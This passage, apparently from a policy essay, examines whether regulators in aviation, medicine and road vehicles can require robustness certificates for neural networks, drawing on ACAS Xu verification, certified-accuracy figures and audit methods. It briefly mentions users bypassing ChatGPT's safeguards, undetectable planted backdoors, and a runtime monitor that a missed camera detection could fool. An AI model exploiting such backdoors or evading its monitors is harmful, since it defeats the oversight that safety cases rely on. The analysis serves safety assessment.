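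EASA asks for evidence of stability that covers the whole domain. One approach is to divide the domain into many small boxes and check the data and the network's stability in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes providing evidence of complete coverage as a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions.

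In November 2025, EASA started turning its guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications responding to the section of the AI Act that includes Article 15. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with a three-month consultation. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) lists "robustness testing" among the evidence the agency expects and does not mention formal methods.

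The guidance is also expanding to systems that are harder to verify. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations in which no person may be present.

### A trial on aircraft bearings

EASA and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, tried formal methods on an industrial neural network in a project called ForMuLA and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings on an aircraft, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

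The researchers turned several requirements into mathematical properties. One was monotonicity, which for a bearing means that the estimated remaining life should not rise as signs of wear increase. To keep the computation manageable, they replaced requirements covering all inputs with local ones around a representative set of test points, so the proofs do not cover some inputs between those points.

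EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. The trial is good evidence that a maker can fit proofs into an approval process. It was a fairly undemanding test, though, because the network's output goes to maintenance staff and does not steer the aircraft.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Complete verification works best on the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. A large table already lists the best manoeuvre for each kind of encounter, and Galibert and colleagues describe the network's task as matching that table completely. The aim is to save memory, since the table takes more than 2 gigabytes and the networks need about 3 megabytes.

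Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible instructions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six hidden layers of 50, and about 13,000 parameters.

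Katz and colleagues expressed ten safety properties in terms of these inputs. For example, when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "no turn". Their program, Reluplex, proved this for 42 networks in about eight hours in total. Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove that one network advises "no turn" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. It also found counterexamples to two properties, one of which failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. For two other properties, it ran out of time on at least one network.

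Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning program settled each question about ACAS Xu within two minutes, mostly with proofs.

These proofs can cover every encounter within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds, including encounters that nobody has tested, while a certificate for a photograph covers only small changes to that photograph. But the proofs do not show that the networks always give the right advice, because a network could satisfy all ten properties and still advise a bad turn in an encounter that none of them covers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that researchers have used formal verification to prove selected properties, but not to show that a network agrees with its table everywhere.

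Counterexamples can be as useful to engineers as proofs. Cofer describes how a verifier was used to analyse a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. The verifier also found a counterexample in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

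### Why the method does not carry over to cameras

Dividing the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 20 steps gives 3.2 million boxes, which a computer can check one by one. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so dividing each range into only two steps gives 2 to the power of 150,528 boxes. Verifiers avoid checking most boxes separately, but no known shortcut makes a search of that size practical.

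Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write down what to prove. "The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on five numbers, but "the picture shows a runway" can't be written as limits on pixel values, and writing an exact rule for it would amount to solving the recognition problem without the network. Engineers can instead take a labelled picture and prove that small changes to it will not alter the network's answer. EASA mentions this kind of local evaluation, which does not show how the network handles a new runway or different weather.

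Cofer therefore recommended starting with networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs, "not images". He thought such networks could eventually perform even the most safety-critical functions, if the maker could show that they have no unintended behaviour. The maker could use formal methods for this, in his view, but could also use conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing instead.

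For more complex networks, one option is to put a conventional program in charge of safety. Cofer describes a test aircraft on which a network and a backup program each planned a way around other traffic. A separate monitor predicted where each plan would lead and could switch to the backup. The team also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. Engineers then have to establish that the monitor and backup work, which can be easier than proving that the network does. But the monitor also needs reliable information. If it relies on a camera that misses another aircraft, it may approve a dangerous plan.

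### The joint aviation standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. SAE's first vote on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft.

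The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation engineers grade functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, so a maker could not use it to get a network approved for a level A or B function, even if the network were small enough to verify completely. The committee describes this limit as a cautious way to introduce a new technology.

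Information security is outside the first edition's scope, so the standard will not specify what makers must show about deliberate attacks. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security has the same target date.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly reviews evidence of how well a device works for its intended patients. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients and clinical settings, with separate results for relevant groups of patients. Such testing helps reveal accidental failures, for example when a network has learned the peculiarities of one hospital's scanner.

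The same draft lists evasion, in which someone crafts or alters inputs to cause a wrong classification, among the security threats to such devices. The FDA recommends security testing suited to the model's risks, including penetration tests and fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to the software to check for crashes or unexpected behavior. An adversarial scan is usually a well-formed file, so a device could pass ordinary fuzz tests and still misclassify it. The draft does not set a perturbation radius or a minimum accuracy under attack, or call for robustness certificates.

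Because the FDA puts so much weight on diagnostic performance, a maker has little reason to choose a more robust network if it is less accurate on ordinary scans. In experiments by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on tissue slides by about 12 percentage points. The images were tiny and the networks were not medical products, but a loss even close to that size would be hard to justify to a reviewer unless attacks seriously threatened the device.

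### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155, which the EU, Japan and others apply to new vehicles, requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for how it manages cybersecurity. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, add protective measures and test whether they work. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, examines the documents and checks a sample of the measures on a vehicle. The regulation's list of threats concentrates on areas such as servers, communication links and software updates. A sticker on a road sign fits this list poorly because the attacker never gains access to the car's electronics.

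Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, the maker builds a structured argument, supported by evidence, that errors by the AI will not create an unreasonable risk. That evidence could include robustness certificates, but the maker can also use tests, analysis of the data and safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle.

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, requires the maker to present a safety case and show that it manages safety properly throughout the system's life. Assessors examine both and test the vehicle's behaviour on tracks and roads. The maker must also monitor the system in use and report safety problems.

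None of the three documents requires a proof that a network's predictions are stable. Testing the whole vehicle has an advantage over certifying only its network, since Wang and colleagues found that a car's memory for road signs can stop stickers from working even when they fool the recognition model. But road tests find only the failures that occur during them, and a calculated attack might never appear in millions of kilometres of ordinary driving.

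### NIST on certified defences

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose advice on AI is voluntary, identified adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion that had held up, in its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It saw considerable potential in formal verification, but noted that the method scales poorly to large networks, needs a lot of computation and supports only some types of network operation. All these defences also involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and NIST regarded designing models that are both robust and accurate as an open problem.

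The 2026 verification competition partly supports this assessment. Even small transformers remained hard for the leading verifier, but it solved the few problems involving a very large image network, so network size alone now seems less of an obstacle than NIST suggested.

### Comparing the sectors

The table compares EASA's guidance, the FDA's draft and the UN vehicle rules.

| Sector | What the maker measures | Who checks it | What happens without a proof |
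|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Performance, stability and robustness across the operating domain | EASA | The maker relies on tests, and may have to limit the network's role or add a backup |
| Medical devices | Performance on representative patients, plus security tests | FDA reviewers | The review proceeds on clinical and security evidence |
| Road vehicles | Security measures and the behaviour of the whole vehicle | An approval authority or a technical service | The maker relies on tests, argument and monitoring |

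Proofs matter most in aviation because EASA asks makers to verify stability across the whole operating domain, which tests alone can rarely do. EASA also adjusts its demands to how much people rely on the system. For instance, it suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A maker that cannot prove enough about a network may therefore still be able to use it if a person or a conventional program checks the result.

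In the other two sectors, a certificate can strengthen a maker's case but has no defined role in approval. A car maker could include certified results in its safety case, for example, but the authority would still assess the whole vehicle. Its assessors would also need the expertise to judge whether the certified radius is relevant to the changes an attacker could make on a real road.

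## Whether regulators can reasonably require certificates

None of the regulators described so far requires a robustness certificate. Some researchers think makers should have to supply proofs where a failure would be grave, while others would rely on testing, monitoring and risk management. A middle position is to have makers disclose what they can prove, or to require proofs only for some components. Most of these researchers wrote about AI safety in general or about research priorities, so their arguments apply only partly to a legal duty to certify robustness.

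### Proof where failure would be grave

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe, and experimental tests alone would not be enough. The team includes Christian Szegedy, who co-wrote the 2013 study of adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

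They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss a serious failure, and an attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that testers have no practical way to find unless they know what triggers it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable), a model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. A robustness certificate is a small example of this approach. Its specification is that the prediction stays the same, and its model of the world is that an attacker can change the input by at most ε. The full proposal is much more ambitious because it concerns harm to people.

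It is also more flexible than a demand for complete proofs. A proven upper limit on the probability of harm would count, and partial results, such as a verified backup controller for a car, would be useful. Developers would have to write down their assumptions, so regulators and the public could challenge them.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, come closer to the legal question. They regard resistance to small changes, measured by a norm, as a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security is critical, though they acknowledge that real attackers can make other changes. But nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and if a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. They were defending a line of research, and they noted that companies were willing to deploy models without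 certified defences.

### Tests and risk management instead

Critics of formal verification reply that a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and someone still has to show that the description matches the real world. For example, engineers formally checked the computer design that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this could not rule out a defective transistor or a crash from another cause. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, welcomes formally verified software tools but does not see them as a substitute for other safety work.

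This objection is strong against proofs that an AI system will never harm anyone, but weaker against robustness certificates, which cover a precisely defined set of inputs, those within ε of a given one. The remaining doubt is whether attackers will stay within that distance.

Lawyers can reach the same position through proportionality, the principle that a duty should not go further than its purpose requires. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as accepting some remaining risk. They also quote the European Commission's reason for regulating accuracy and robustness even though makers already have to ensure their products work. The Commission wanted "substandard operators" to improve their procedures. A rule with that aim would require what competent companies can already achieve rather than a standard nobody has met.

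Proportionality can also support requiring certificates. Safety regulators often expect companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. If a proof costs little to produce and covers a realistic attack, a company would struggle to justify leaving it out.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the 2026 amendment mainly provided more time. A general duty to supply proofs would add to those demands.

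### Disclosure, or proofs for some components

A disclosure rule would require companies to state their products' certified accuracy at a declared radius, without setting a minimum. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, provide much of the reasoning for such a rule, although they write for researchers rather than legislators. They warn that certificates may amount to "security theater", because words like "guarantee" lead users to expect more than a proof about small changes to an input. A company that trusts its certificates too much may neglect other protections.

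They want researchers to state the limits of each certificate clearly and to compare methods by computing time, hardware and how easily the work can be split across machines. They also point out that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because all or none of the other examples in a dataset might lie within that distance of an input. A useful disclosure would therefore include the norm, the input size, the clean accuracy and the usual distance to the nearest example with a different label.

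Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates for individual inputs only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who sees a certificate knows that there is no adversarial example within the radius, and can search more efficiently outside it. A rule requiring disclosure of one overall percentage is compatible with their advice, because the percentage does not give an attacker this information about any particular input.

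A regulator could also require proofs for only some of a product's components. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for building systems from smaller verified parts, starting with the hardware. For example, a regulator could require proofs for a machine's emergency-stop controller but only tests for the camera network that supplies its input.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in a million uses. Two image classifiers may not fail independently under attack, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

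### A hypothetical rule for image classifiers

Suppose a regulator required makers to certify at least 90% of an image classifier's correct answers at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues report the best ImageNet results from a method whose certificates carry no chance of error. Their largest LipNeXt network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, so it certifies 72% of its correct answers and would fail. It would need 51.3% certified accuracy to pass.

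The table compares the certified network with the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, which has 91.0% clean accuracy. The table treats every attack on the ordinary classifier as successful, which favours the certified network.

| Per 1,000 images | Ordinary classifier | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 910 | 570 |
| Wrong without an attack | 90 | 430 |
| Correct and certified | 0 | 412 |
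| Wrong if someone attacks every image within the radius | 1,000 | At most 588 |

A maker that switched to the certified network would get 340 more ordinary errors per 1,000 images and still break the rule. Certification may not cause all of the increase, since the two networks also differ in design and training.

A classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each picture might pass. The one built by Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, more than three times the radius in the rule. The regulator would have to accept that a certificate has a small chance of being wrong and that each picture requires thousands of passes through the network.

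### The same rule for a controller

The rule also works badly for a controller with few inputs, but for a different reason. Suppose a collision-avoidance controller should advise a turn whenever another aircraft is closer than 2.75 kilometres. Its only input is the distance, from 0 to 10 kilometres, which the maker rescales to between 0 and 1.

A radius of 36/255 then corresponds to about 1.4 kilometres. If the other aircraft's distance is within 1.4 kilometres of the threshold, the right answer changes inside the radius, so no correct controller can be certified there. If all distances are equally common, this rules out 28% of encounters. Even a perfect controller could be certified on only 72% of its answers, the same share as LipNeXt, and would also fail.

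Setting the radius to match the sensor's error would solve this. With an error of 50 metres, only 1% of encounters would be impossible to certify, and a perfect controller would pass easily.

A better rule for controllers would name the properties to be proved, such as those that verifiers can now quickly prove or disprove for the ACAS Xu networks. Verification does not change the network, so accuracy can fall only if the verifier finds a fault and the maker has to retrain. Such a legal requirement looks reasonable, provided engineers can agree on the properties.

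### Choosing the radius and the norm

The radius of 36/255 is a research convention. Hu and colleagues describe it as widely used for Lipschitz networks, while researchers who use smoothing often report results at radius 1. Neither figure comes from a study of what attackers do to a product. At radius 1, the best LipNeXt network certifies only 55% of its correct answers, so a regulator who chose that radius would set a much harder test than one who chose 36/255.

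If makers could choose the radius and norm themselves, they would have an incentive to pick ones that make their products look more robust. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a change whose ℓ2 length is about 86 times as large as an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but a buyer might think 36/255 is the larger limit. Disclosure would therefore need a standard format, perhaps with examples of the largest changes covered.

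A single radius set in legislation would not work for every product, but a standards body could choose one for each type. The radius should cover the changes that an attacker could realistically make. It also has to be small enough that no change within it alters the correct answer. Mangal and colleagues express this second condition by requiring any two possible inputs with different correct labels to be at least 2ε apart, where ε is the radius. If attackers can make larger changes than this allows, no radius meets both conditions, and the maker needs other protection, such as control over who can submit files.

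How much harm is acceptable is partly a political question, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally settle by collective deliberation. Engineers could then translate the answer into technical limits, though this is much easier for the error of a distance sensor than for changes to the pixels of a photograph.

### Whether lost accuracy would do more harm than attacks

The figures for the hypothetical rule give a rough estimate of how common attacks must be for LipNeXt to make fewer errors than the ordinary classifier. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the ordinary classifier makes 90 + 910q errors per 1,000, and LipNeXt makes at most 430 + 158q. These are equal when q is about 45%. Even if LipNeXt withstood every attack on an image it normally gets right, attackers would have to alter 37% of all images before it made fewer errors, and few products face attacks that frequent.

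Some errors are more harmful than others, though. If attackers alter 10 of every 1,000 images, LipNeXt avoids about four of the ordinary classifier's ten errors on those images but makes about 337 more errors than that classifier on the other 990. LipNeXt does less harm overall only if an error on an attacked image is at least 82 times as harmful as an error on an unaltered one.

This is implausible for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it may be plausible for a face-recognition system that guards a building. The attacker chooses when to attack, and letting in one intruder could be worse than briefly delaying 82 employees. Supporters of certificates are right that the average number of attacks is a poor guide to such cases. But a system that wrongly refused 43% of its users would be useless even if it were secure, so the maker would need something other than this network.

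Makers can also use certificates to decide which answers to trust. Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs that fail certification or passing them to a person. With LipNeXt, at least 158 of every 1,000 images, and perhaps as many as 588, would go to a reviewer, because the network classifies 158 correctly but cannot certify them. Wrong answers that pass certification would still get through. Human review could work for a few hundred passport applications a day, but not for a moving car.

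### Meeting the rule without making a product safer

A program that gives every picture the same answer would satisfy the hypothetical rule. On ImageNet it would be right on about one picture in 1,000, but it could certify all of its correct answers. Cullen and colleagues give a similar example, a classifier that always gives the same answer with a 75% share of the vote. With noise of σ = 0.25, each of its answers would have a certified radius of about 0.17, more than the rule requires.

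The rule can also favour the worse of two serious networks. Hu and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results for an older design, SOC, trained with generated images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 | Share of correct answers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 86.6% | 78.2% | 90.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | 88.1% |

SOC would pass and LipNeXt would fail, although LipNeXt is right more often and certifies more pictures. This is because the ratio falls when a network learns to classify more pictures correctly but can't certify them all. Requiring a minimum certified accuracy across all test pictures, together with a minimum clean accuracy, would remove the incentive to avoid such improvements and would exclude the program that always gives the same answer.

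A better formula would not stop makers from training networks just to meet the certification requirement. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for 36/255. A maker whose main threat was stickers would gain little security from such a network. Cullen and colleagues suggest that simply recording certificates may be enough to satisfy an audit in a small organisation. A certificate should therefore not excuse a maker from its other security duties.

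### Whether an assessor could check the result

In one respect, certificates are easier to check than attack results. Jung and Szyller point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate. A claim of 50% accuracy under attack already allows for failures, so no single attack can refute it.

The assessor's work depends on the method. Brau and colleagues point out that each Lipschitz certificate needs only a single pass through the network. The assessor's main task is therefore to confirm that the network's stated Lipschitz constant is correct. For a network with orthogonal layers, much of that check is multiplying each weight matrix by its transpose and confirming that the result is the identity matrix, within rounding error.

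Checking a network not designed for certification takes far longer. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which verifiers needed up to five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network and left at least a fifth of the images undecided. At five minutes each, 1,000 images would take about three and a half days. Smoothing takes so much computing time that researchers usually certify only 500 images, or 1% of ImageNet's validation set.

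With only 1,000 images, sampling error could determine the result in a borderline case. The assessor should also use images that the maker has never seen.

Software that certifies robustness can have bugs, so assessors would need reliable tools of their own. Cullen and colleagues suggest following the example of OpenDP, an open project for privacy software whose contributors review both the code and the proofs. But under the AI Act, most makers of Annex III systems assess their own products, and a proof that only its author has checked would be weak evidence, even if an outsider could check it easily.

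### Whether a rule could force progress

Supporters of strict rules could point to car emissions. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in new cars' carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 1975, although manufacturers had no proven way to achieve it. They won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and new cars met the original limits by the early 1980s.

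The law on car exhaust limited the pollution itself, whereas a certificate measures resistance to only one kind of change to the input, so a maker could satisfy a certification rule and still leave the product open to other kinds of attack. Chemists already knew that a catalyst could clean exhaust gas, and the difficulty was making one cheap and durable enough for a car. No known method would bring certified ImageNet networks close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

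In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 rose from 35.0% for LiResNet, a 2023 design, to 41.2% for LipNeXt in January 2026. At that rate, about two points a year, LipNeXt's successors would need roughly five years to reach the 51.3% that the rule requires at today's clean accuracy. But the rule is based on the share of correct answers that are certified, and that share fell from 77% for LiResNet to 72% for LipNeXt.

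Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory can make engineering safer, but not that a legal deadline would produce the theory.

A strict rule might make companies invest in certification, but they could also switch to simpler software or withdraw the product. To reduce that risk, a regulator could announce a future threshold for one type of product and postpone it if no company came close to meeting it. This approach makes the most sense where small systems already pass and the remaining problem is cost.

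### What each side needs to be true

A general duty to supply proofs is easiest to defend if accurate, certifiable networks exist and training can find them. If gradient descent or superposition causes the vulnerability to adversarial examples, the case for the duty is stronger, because better training or larger networks might remove the vulnerability without losing useful patterns. Mangal and colleagues, building on work by Yang and colleagues, argue that wide spacing between the categories would make accurate, certifiable networks possible, but they don't show how to train one.

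If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, requiring certificates is harder to justify, because a certified network has to give up patterns that help it on ordinary inputs, which would cause a lasting loss of accuracy. The loss could still be small, since people recognise pictures well without relying much on such patterns. A regulator might also accept a large loss where attacks are likely and very harmful.

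Opponents of requiring certificates rely less on any one explanation of adversarial examples. Their case is stronger if non-robust features are useful, especially in medicine, where these features seem to add several points of diagnostic accuracy. But even if every adversarial example came from poor training, opponents could still argue that today's proofs are too loose or that real attackers use other methods. Their case would be much weaker if someone certified a network at a realistic radius with almost no loss of accuracy.

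A rule requiring companies to disclose certified accuracy does not depend on why that accuracy is low. A buyer can see from a low figure that little has been proved about the product's robustness, whether the reason is the data, the training or the method of proof.

### What an assessor could use today

The most direct alternative to a certificate is an adaptive attack test, in which experts who know how the product works design attacks for it. The attacks can include stickers, rotations and other changes that certificates rarely cover, and the test can cover the whole product. But a good result may only mean that the testers were not skilled enough, as with the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. An assessor should therefore use outside testers, record how much time and access they had, and repeat the test when better attacks appear.

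Counting failures in ordinary use can't replace such a test. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below three per million miles in similar conditions. But this is almost no evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can create conditions that rarely occur by chance.

Jung and Szyller propose a different kind of audit that uses planted training examples called canaries. The auditor takes training pictures that a reference network finds hard to classify and labels each one with the most likely wrong category. After training, the auditor selects the canaries for which the network has learned the wrong label, then tries to make the network return the original label by slightly changing the picture.

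This worked for 91.10% of the learned canaries on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and with 1% of the training pictures replaced. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.82% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly. A network trained with TRADES, another robust training method, had nearly the same accuracy under ordinary attacks (49.79%, compared with 51.31%), but only 64.29% of its canaries changed back. The audit can reveal differences between training methods that don't show up in accuracy under ordinary attacks.

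The 91% figure measures how easily an "attack" can move the network off a false label. The auditor deliberately picks pictures near a decision boundary and gives them wrong labels, so a successful attack makes the network name what the picture actually shows. That should be easier than making it give a wrong answer. The figure therefore does not show that 91% of some group of real inputs is unsafe, and its connection to real attacks is still uncertain.

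The audit also needs the training data, full access to the model and a new training run. It tests the maker's training method more than the finished product, unless the maker sells the network that contains the canaries. Planting the canaries lowered clean accuracy from 84.22% to 81.16% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, networks trained with the three robust methods without certificates learned only 2% to 15% of the planted labels, which left few canaries to test.

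For certified networks, the audit checks the certificates. Jung and Szyller tried it on randomized smoothing and on CROWN-IBP, and no canary changed back within its certified radius. With smoothing, the canaries' radius averaged 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary pictures. An assessor could use the audit to look for faulty certificates where they are most likely to fail, though finding none would not prove that the certifying program is correct.
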